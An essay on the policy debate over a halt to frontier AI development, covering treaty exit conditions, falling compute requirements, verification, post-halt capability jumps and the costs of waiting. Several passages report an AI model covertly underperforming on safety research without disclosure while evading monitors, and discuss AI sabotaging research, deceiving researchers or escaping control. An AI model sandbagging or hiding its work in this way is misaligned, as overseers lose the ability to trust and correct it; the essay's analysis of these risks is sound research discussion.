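Most proposals for a halt assume that it will end one day, but few explain how. Finke looked for models in earlier treaties on nuclear arms, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None had specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly describe how one country can leave early, and several let it do so if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

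Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by four criteria. Most importantly, a condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has fallen, even if companies try to meet it only on paper. It should also leave countries in control of their own affairs, be easy to verify and, least importantly, have worked in earlier agreements.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | National control | Verifiability | Precedent |
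|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body proposes later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Ending a halt on a fixed date is simple, but companies could spend the halt preparing to race as soon as it ended. A lack of incidents during the halt would be weak evidence that resuming development is safe, because the systems in use would be less powerful than the ones the halt prevented. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

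As a condition for ending a halt, progress in safety gets the highest rating for accuracy, but nobody has agreed how to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the risk of catastrophe, though governments might reject its estimate. The council could instead check whether researchers had solved a list of problems, such as proving that a system will not produce harmful output. Tests can be misleading. In an example Finke gives, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers in 10 cases, and none succeeded in all 10. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all 10 within five days.

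Scher and colleagues propose several conditions for ending their halt, including expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years, with limits in force from the start. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

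### Four months' notice

Under Finke's plan, a country could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a holdout that obtains enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the holdout could start, and stay ahead of it.

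This notice period is fairly short. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had shorter ones. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention must give three months' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

The calculation assumes that members notice the construction at once. If they took two months to notice, the holdout could train for two months before members were free to respond, although members would probably have many more chips. The period would also need to be shorter if construction were faster. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no holdout had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, since such clauses have caused disputes in other treaties.

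### Powers that outlast the danger

A body that can find and disable any large cluster could use this power for purposes other than safety. The United States and China might keep limits on everyone else after the danger has passed, while exempting their own companies. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think an uncontrolled race creates more. Finke warns that a global AI project, one of the suggested ways out of a halt, could become powerful compared with any single country.

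The proposal for shared deterrence has the most detailed safeguards. Its international body could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safe systems and defences. The body's leaders would serve fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. States would gradually regain control of computing power as conditions stabilised. Finke relies more on the expiry date and on letting the parties, rather than the new organisation, make the final decision about exit conditions.

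A country that used its right to withdraw from MIRI's agreement would face the export ban and possibly attempts to disrupt its AI projects, so it might not be free to leave in practice. Without such measures, though, any member could escape the halt by announcing its departure.

Because the halt has an expiry date, a party that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. If the halt instead lasted until everyone agreed to lift it, a party that benefited from the limits could keep them in place forever. Finke suggests that agreement among some of the parties might be enough to move to the next phase, but the others would then have to accept that group's decision about when AI was safe.

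## Whether stopping gets harder as AI advances

Governments that are not ready for a halt could negotiate one later, but by then they might be unable to enforce it. Eli Tyre raised this problem in 2019 in *(Or, is coordination easier in a long timeline?)*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Tyre imagined that several teams could build human-level AI but all agreed to wait until they knew how to make it safe, and asked whether such an agreement becomes more or less plausible over time.

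Tyre thought coordination might become less plausible mainly because cheaper computing power lets more groups afford a project and because more well-funded teams enter the field. In 2019, Tyre was reasonably confident that if anyone built human-level AI within a year, it would be DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Tyre expected the leader to be much less obvious in 15 years, but this happened in about half that time.

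Stopping might also become easier if warnings about AI became widely accepted, companies got better at protecting their secrets, or governments got better at watching developers. Tyre was unsure about most of these trends. Methods for evading surveillance might improve just as quickly, and if excitement about AI collapsed for a while, people might conclude that the danger had never been real.

The answers were just as divided. Rohin Shah expected people to find it easier to commit early, because a distant benefit is less painful to give up than an imminent one. When someone objected that distant harms also feel less pressing, Shah conceded that this reason could not be the full explanation but kept the prediction. Another reader expected impressive demonstrations to draw in more competitors, and thought the White House would start a second Manhattan Project if it saw AI the way the leading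 companies did. Five years later, a congressional commission recommended something close to that.

One reader thought a request to wait would become more persuasive once safety researchers could name the problem they still had to solve and show that it was solvable. Jimdrix_Hendri suggested learning from international rules on genetic research. The most pessimistic reader thought time made no difference, because nobody can get literally everyone to give up something valuable.

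That claim is too strong, since a halt can also rely on keeping chips away from people who never agreed to it. But this can work only while dangerous systems require a lot of chips.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute today, and better methods divide that amount by three each year. After four years, it takes 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so a developer could soon reach the capability without exceeding it.

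The threefold rate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates are higher and very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls about tenfold a year and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the requirement fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025, and forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The table uses Ho's estimate and interval alongside the older rate.

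| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after four years | Years until the need drops below 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Tenfold | 10²² | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | 2.4 |

MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered, so the last column shows roughly how long it would be before inspectors could miss the training run altogether. The estimates range from a little over two years to more than 13.

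Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, and partly because models soon become too capable for the tests researchers use to compare them. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training. A critic argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers found.

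A halt might also slow the fall in the compute needed for training by more than its limits on research suggest, because some of the savings come from distilling stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If a halt came before anyone had built a dangerous system, a developer who broke it would have no such system to distil.

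Other compute savings appear mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues at larger scales, a small hidden cluster gains less from new methods than assumed in the table. However, the researchers extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸.

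The cost of running a model is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has dropped fivefold to tenfold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost between $1 and $16 in four years. Once somebody has built a dangerous model, a rule on training does not keep the cost of running it from falling.

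### More builders, more users and more copies

Every additional developer is another party that has to comply. If each has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five developers and 36% with 20. This is only a rough guide, because real developers influence one another and some are too small to matter.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI study, examines how governments could lose the ability to stop AI development. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in fairly few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and smugglers hide others. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it begins, so a long public negotiation could make a halt harder to enforce. Better methods of distributed training would let developers combine many clusters that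 are each too small to attract attention.

The political obstacles grow as well. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and more people are coming to rely on it for work, medical research or companionship. AI companies will have more money for lobbying and could use their own systems to sway public opinion. Barnett's proposal would let people keep using existing AI during a halt, which would reduce opposition but not satisfy investors who were counting on better models.

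Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. Barnett's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, look like this:

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners find ways to fool the monitors | Governments lose track of existing or new chips | |
| Training limits | | Developers can train across scattered sites; limits on research fail | Methods become more efficient; a new kind of AI needs far less compute |
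| Dangerous models | | | Someone builds one, releases it or lets it run by itself |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspections or won't enforce the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | |

A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because it is easy to copy. Training it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still have no way to prove to a rival that it had done so.

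If governments agree to a halt before anyone builds a dangerous model, they have to control only large training runs. If they wait until afterwards, they also have to watch every cluster that could run the model, including very small ones. Barnett expects this to be much harder, and perhaps impossible.

### AI that does AI research

Governments will also have less time to react if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives some of the company's internal evidence. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In one regular test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The best Claude model made the program about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April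 2026. A skilled researcher takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Claude was less impressive at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real projects when a researcher had taken a detour, and showed Claude the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the project turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated Claude's suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

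In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude rated how automated they were. The ratings could be biased, though a constant bias would not explain such a large rise in six months.

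METR published an outside check in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

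Anthropic's own August risk report was slightly more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Signs of the same trend appear elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. It also gives one reason the acceleration might level off. Even millions of AI researchers would have to divide up a problem and combine their results, and some problems are hard to divide.

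Suppose governments need six months to notice a dangerous trend, agree on what it means and act. If AI advances twice as fast as before, it will make what used to be 12 months' worth of progress in that time. Across METR's range, it will make roughly eight to 18 months' worth.

The time to react to cheating can shrink even during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. When the halt starts, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it learns mostly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. But if computing power keeps doubling every six months, a follower that starts cheating two years into the halt would need only 5.7 months.

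With a shorter warning time, countries need closer monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the halt. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no agreement at all if it cost twice as much. These figures rest on assumed costs and benefits, but they point to a problem for any long halt that lets countries keep adding chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, for example. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's draft allows, would give countries longer to react.

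### What could make a later agreement easier

Governments and companies may become more willing to stop as AI advances, even as stopping gets harder to enforce. An alarming incident can change minds faster than an argument. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, who had been one of the leading advocates of faster development, described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident led OpenAI to pause its own model training, and Altman later suggested that society might need a slower pace to adapt.

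Public concern has also spread, as Tyre hoped. In 2019, Tyre could say only that the main arguments about AI safety had gone from fringe to respectable among people who followed the subject. By February 2026, more than two-thirds of likely American voters agreed with a conditional ban on superintelligence. Opinion could still reverse if several years passed without a serious accident, or if AI produced a popular medical breakthrough.

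Inspectors may have better tools later, but only if somebody pays to develop them. The Oxford researchers who studied verification thought that after about five years of serious work, countries could check what data centres compute. Barnett recommends steps governments could take without restricting AI development: requiring new chips to report their location, encouraging small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them, keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and exchanging data centre locations with rivals. These steps would be useful even to a government that currently opposes a halt, because they would let it change its mind later.

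Negotiators might also have fewer companies to persuade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer would need about 625 times as much compute in four years to stay at the frontier. Few companies could afford this, which would make it easier for them to negotiate with one another.

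But in the same four years, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could come within reach of a small cluster. If only the most advanced systems of the time are dangerous, an agreement among a handful of rich companies would cover them. If systems become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, those companies can prevent the danger only until others reach that level. A later agreement might therefore be easier to sign but much harder to enforce.

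Willingness to stop is also harder to predict than the fall in compute requirements. A frightening but survivable accident could make stopping seem urgent, but nobody can predict when one will happen, and the model involved might already be too widespread to recall. Barnett's preparations are valuable partly because they don't require anyone to guess whether willingness to stop will come before falling compute requirements make stopping too difficult.

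### A danger line nobody can see

Some people who want an early halt argue that no one will know when AI is about to become too dangerous, because predictions made before training are unreliable and tests made afterwards may miss an ability. Barnett makes the same argument about other changes that governments might regret. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether an AI system can start a chain of self-improvement without human help. If development has to stop before AI becomes too dangerous, and nobody can tell when that will be, the only safe time to stop is while systems are still clearly harmless.

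One objection is that this reasoning would justify stopping in any year, whatever happens, so it doesn't help anyone choose when to stop. It applied equally in 2019, when models were far weaker than today's, but stopping then would have deprived the world of several years of useful AI for no gain in safety. Developers have since trained dozens of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without a catastrophe.

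The best reply is that people can be uncertain where the line is and still think some steps are riskier than others. Suppose a country would gain 10 from a new generation of models and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. It should stop when it thinks the next generation has more than a 1% chance of causing one. In 2019, it might have put that chance at one in 10,000, for an expected loss of 0.1, so it should have continued. If it now sees AI leading a quarter of a major developer's research and raises its estimate to 2%, the expected loss is 20, so it should stop.

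This answers the objection in principle, but the decision now depends entirely on the estimate. A government that puts the chance at 0.1% will continue, and it can point to years of safe releases. That record is good evidence about systems people have already used, but much weaker evidence about one with a new ability, such as doing research without supervision.

Scher and colleagues' draft leaves the smallest training runs unrestricted because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. It sets the upper limit low in case better methods make smaller runs dangerous. People who expect methods to improve slowly will think the limit is too low.

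### Anthropic's case for an option to stop

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it thinks the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development if it needs to, but does not call for an immediate halt. Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they consider unlikely. AI could do most of the research while people choose its direction, and they think the evidence points towards this. Or AI could design its own successors without people, in which case small flaws in one model could grow as it builds the next, until people lose control.

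A pause would require several leading developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide. Favaro and Clark admit that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a company that cheated could get ahead. They think a single company could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

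Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, called a slowdown "literally impossible" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He doubted that Anthropic wanted one and said that Elon Musk would never slow down, even leaving China aside. He also thought that AI writing more code showed only that it was useful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before it published its warning about self-improvement.

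Later events have weakened parts of this criticism. METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast is harder to dismiss than a count of lines of code, despite the redactions. Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing three months after Giansiracusa's prediction. But voicing support for a slowdown requires no action, and xAI has yet to show that it would carry one out.

Goldstein's criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* is more useful because he accepts the warning. He thinks Anthropic understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. A pause would need China's participation, but Anthropic's article never mentions China, and Goldstein thinks China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. The day before Anthropic's article appeared, OpenAI argued that democratic governments,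 not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

None of these obstacles makes a slowdown impossible, but most take years to remove. Favaro and Clark point out that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and that there will not be that much time for AI. If they are right, governments would have to start building ways to verify a pause well before agreeing to one.

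## What a halt gains and costs at different stages

If governments could enforce a single two-year halt, they could start it now, wait until AI does most AI research, or wait until developers are about to build superintelligence. A later start gives safety researchers stronger systems to study and work with, but makes a mistake during the halt more dangerous.

| Start of the halt | What researchers could study | How AI could help them | What could go wrong |
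|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Today's models and agents | With tasks that people can define and score | The lessons may not apply to stronger systems |
| When AI does most AI research | Systems close to the dangerous ones | With most of the work, if people can trust it | AI may sabotage the research, or developers may pass this stage before anyone stops them |
| Just below superintelligence | Nearly the finished system | With almost everything | The system may deceive the people studying it, or escape |

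The first two options may be only a year or two apart, given how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research rose in 2026.

### Reasons to stop early

Some people who fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world try to build a safe one first. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, suggested also trying to keep anyone from building such machines, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they would be. She thought safety researchers were too quick to dismiss this as impossible. They readily take on enormous technical problems, and slowing AI may be no harder than designing a safe version of such a machine.

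Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give more urgent reasons in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers do not choose an AI's goals directly, so it may end up with goals nobody intended. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone. Safety methods would therefore have to work on the first attempt, after being tested only on weaker systems.

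Stopping early also leaves room for error. Suppose a government estimates that models become dangerous at 100 times today's training compute. If it stops now, that estimate could be 50 times too high without putting anyone in danger. If it plans to stop at 80 times today's compute, models would become dangerous before the stop if the true level were just over 20% lower than estimated. Researchers can also study a weak system without having to trust it, because although it may lie to them, it can do less with the deception.

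Institutions also need time to prepare, and more capable AI may not make parliaments act faster. Carl Shulman, a researcher who favours a later halt, says that in the 2000s he might have put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at 10%, partly because he expected several decades of preparation. He later raised his estimate to 20–25%, after only about 15 of those years had passed, according to *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more*.

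### What researchers learn from stronger models

Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), expected a pause to bring a "winter" for safety research, in which progress would stall and plausible but false theories would become accepted because researchers would have no new evidence to refute them. She thought this had happened before, when safety researchers wrongly expected AIs to pursue a single goal rigidly.

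Later events support part of her argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. The model failed in ways existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. A halt in 2023 would have left researchers without a model that could fail in these ways.

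But the same episode supports Yudkowsky and Soares. Tests that OpenAI had developed before using the model failed to predict its behaviour. OpenAI could correct the problem because the failures were survivable, and a superintelligence's failures might not be.

Belrose's winter is also less likely if researchers can keep experimenting during the halt. They could spend years studying the models of 2026, which are far stronger than those of 2023. Her objection is stronger against a halt that also restricts research on training methods, as MIRI's draft would.

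One reader replied that Belrose had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argued that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a global catastrophe, so people who want to continue with one that might should have to justify it. The reader thought the main point in dispute was whether other countries would join the pause.

### Letting AI do the safety research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a "sweet spot" for a halt, when AI systems can speed up safety work enormously but cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If AI made safety research five times as fast, a two-year halt at that stage would produce 10 years' worth of research. A two-year halt today would produce less, and a halt just before superintelligence would mean relying on systems that might already be able to take over.

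Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gives three main reasons this might fail. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad. A power-seeking AI may deliberately do safety research badly. Any AI capable enough to help may also be able to escape. Results from 2026 are relevant to the first two.

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers* study, in which AI agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, the agents had a score to improve for each failure. Much of safety research consists of deciding what to measure, and a good score on known failures is weak evidence that a model has no unknown ones.

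Models are much worse at that kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested them on 92 pairs of safety proposals, asking them to choose the better proposal in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) repeated the test and found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The test is small, so a difference of a few points means little, but the results give no sign that newer models are catching up with people.

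OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports a more worrying result. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

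The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and is not evidence that it wanted power. Some of the tasks were unsavoury, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But it did not find the exact cause, and a safety team would have a problem whatever the motive. If AI made the team's research five times as fast and three-eighths of that output was then lost in this way, the team would still work about three times as fast as it did without AI. The greater danger is that the team would trust a method that the AI had tested badly without saying so.

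These results weaken the case for waiting until AI does most of the work, because that case assumes people will be able to trust the work by then. They also suggest that researchers could use an earlier halt to learn how to detect sabotage and judge safety proposals, working with models that are less dangerous if they misbehave.

Waiting for better AI assistance has little appeal for people as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders. According to Carlsmith, they thought in early 2024 that humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave the safety problem to the people who had been enhanced. That could take decades, so their halt would have to last much longer than the two years in the example.

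### Whether political will runs out

Governments may be willing to halt AI development only once. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Shulman said he did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought a pause would do more good later. He argued that once AI automates AI research, having two years for a safety task instead of two months could make an enormous difference, and that clear evidence of what AI could do would make politicians more willing to act.

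Shulman worried that an early pause might use up the chance of a later one. If only the most cautious companies stopped, the least cautious would gain influence. He also thought that, because a pause faces such strong opposition, campaigners should consider whether the same effort might achieve more if it went towards safety research or government supervision of AI companies.

His objection is weaker against the kind of halt this example assumes, since he said he might feel differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. Limited political will could still be a reason to wait. Suppose a two-year halt would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points now and by 15 points once AI does most AI research. If governments can halt only once, waiting is better when the chance that they will halt in time is more than one-third.

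If governments can halt twice, and the two reductions in risk add up, the early halt is worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of the later one by more than 33 percentage points. It could lower that chance if nothing alarming happened and people concluded that stopping had been pointless. But Carlsmith notes that an early halt could also make a later one easier, because governments would have practised working together and built some of what they need to enforce it. He adds that people have good reason to doubt anyone who races towards disaster while promising to stop at the last moment.

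Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), also questions whether a single pause would solve the problem. He would keep limits at each new level of capability and let developers continue when they met the safety standard for the next one. Governments would then not have to guess the best moment to stop, but they would need enough political will to enforce the limits repeatedly.

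### The jump when a halt ends

Even a well-timed halt could make the next stage of development more dangerous by creating an overhang, which is unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability once the halt ends. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the 2023 debate over pausing AI, describes the argument that gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in relatively simple systems. A pause that only delays training may instead lead to a sudden jump to a system far more powerful than anything they have seen.

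Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips when a four-year halt begins, and the number doubles every year. It can't use them for frontier training during the halt, but it will have 1.6 million when the halt ends, so its next training run can use 16 times as much computing power. If researchers also make training methods three times as efficient each year, that run will be 81 times as efficient, and the combined effect will be equivalent to 1,296 times as much computing power. Without the halt, the developer would have made the same increase in four sixfold steps and could have tested a model after each.

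Now suppose the agreement also caps chip production, so that factories only replace chips that wear out. The developer still has 100,000 chips after four years.

| Yearly improvement in methods during the halt | Jump if the number of chips doubles each year | Jump if chip production is capped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | None |
| 1.5-fold | 81-fold | 5-fold |
| Threefold | 1,296-fold | 81-fold |

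The cap makes every jump 16 times smaller. But it doesn't limit better methods, which could still produce a large jump unless the agreement also slowed research. The cap would also leave hospitals and companies with fewer chips to run the AI they were still allowed to use.

Governments could instead let chips accumulate and raise the compute limit in steps when the halt ends. A developer with 1.6 million chips would use only some of them for its first new model. This would allow the same testing between steps as gradual development, but only if the agreement lasted long enough to control the restart. If it collapsed, every developer could use its whole stockpile at once. A production cap protects against this outcome, and chip factories would also need time to expand after the cap ended.

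### What waiting costs

A halt delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that better medicine might cure. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, roughly 600 million people would die during the 10-year delay.

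Carlsmith compares such deaths with the risk that a delay could remove. He rounds current deaths to 60 million a year among 8 billion people, or 0.75%. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of those 8 billion lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves more people alive today than it loses if it reduces the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. This holds even if superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day.

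He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Waiting would also do less harm if people used safer AI to develop medicines during the halt. But Carlsmith's reasoning also counts against some supporters of a halt, who sometimes want one even if the risk is only 1%, or demand something close to proof of safety before it ends. If another year of research would lower a 1% risk by only 0.1 percentage points, people alive today would lose more from the delay than they gained.

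Delay has other downsides that are harder to quantify. A halt could cause a recession, and a halt that governments had presented as brief could become a permanent ban. People would also remain exposed to dangers that a safe superintelligence might have reduced, including misuse of existing AI.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) contains the most detailed model of these losses. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may gain by waiting for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting. He considers only people alive today.

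Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is to build superintelligence now or never, building it gives people longer lives on average if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. By this measure, any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit drops to 33%.

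Waiting becomes attractive once safety research can reduce the risk. In the basic model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *k* measures how quickly the risk shrinks. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, *k* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in eight months.

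| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are mostly short because waiting is nearly useless when safety research is slow and soon becomes unnecessary when it is fast. The best wait also depends on what people want. In the eight-month case, someone who values each future year 3% less than the one before should wait 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, that person should not wait at all.

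Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to hurry. By the same formula, if research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, someone with a 20% chance of dying each year should accept a launch once the risk falls below about 65%.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system that is ready for use, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk shrinks at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 8.1% in the following five. In this scenario, the best pause for people alive today is 1.3 years.

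Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reaching the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full use. This supports a late halt, but the conclusion depends on the burst of research he assumes. The 2026 evidence gives reason to doubt part of that assumption, since a more capable system may do safety work badly and hide it. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says the model does not by itself support any particular policy.

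The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position in Bostrom's paper accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he is one of the existing people the model is meant to benefit. The label is only partly accurate, because Bostrom also recommends a pause, but the model treats as acceptable some risks that many people would refuse.

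### When future generations count

Bostrom's waits are too short even for people alive today. He uses a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is over three times the 0.75% that Carlsmith uses. The real rate is lower because most people are not yet old. With 0.75% in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, since today's population will age.

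Counting future generations makes a bigger difference, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while most deaths from disease do not threaten humanity's survival. Carlsmith therefore replaces the death rate with the chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. He suggests 0.1% a year. The table shows the same kind of calculation for all three rates, assuming that research reduces the AI risk by a tenth each year.

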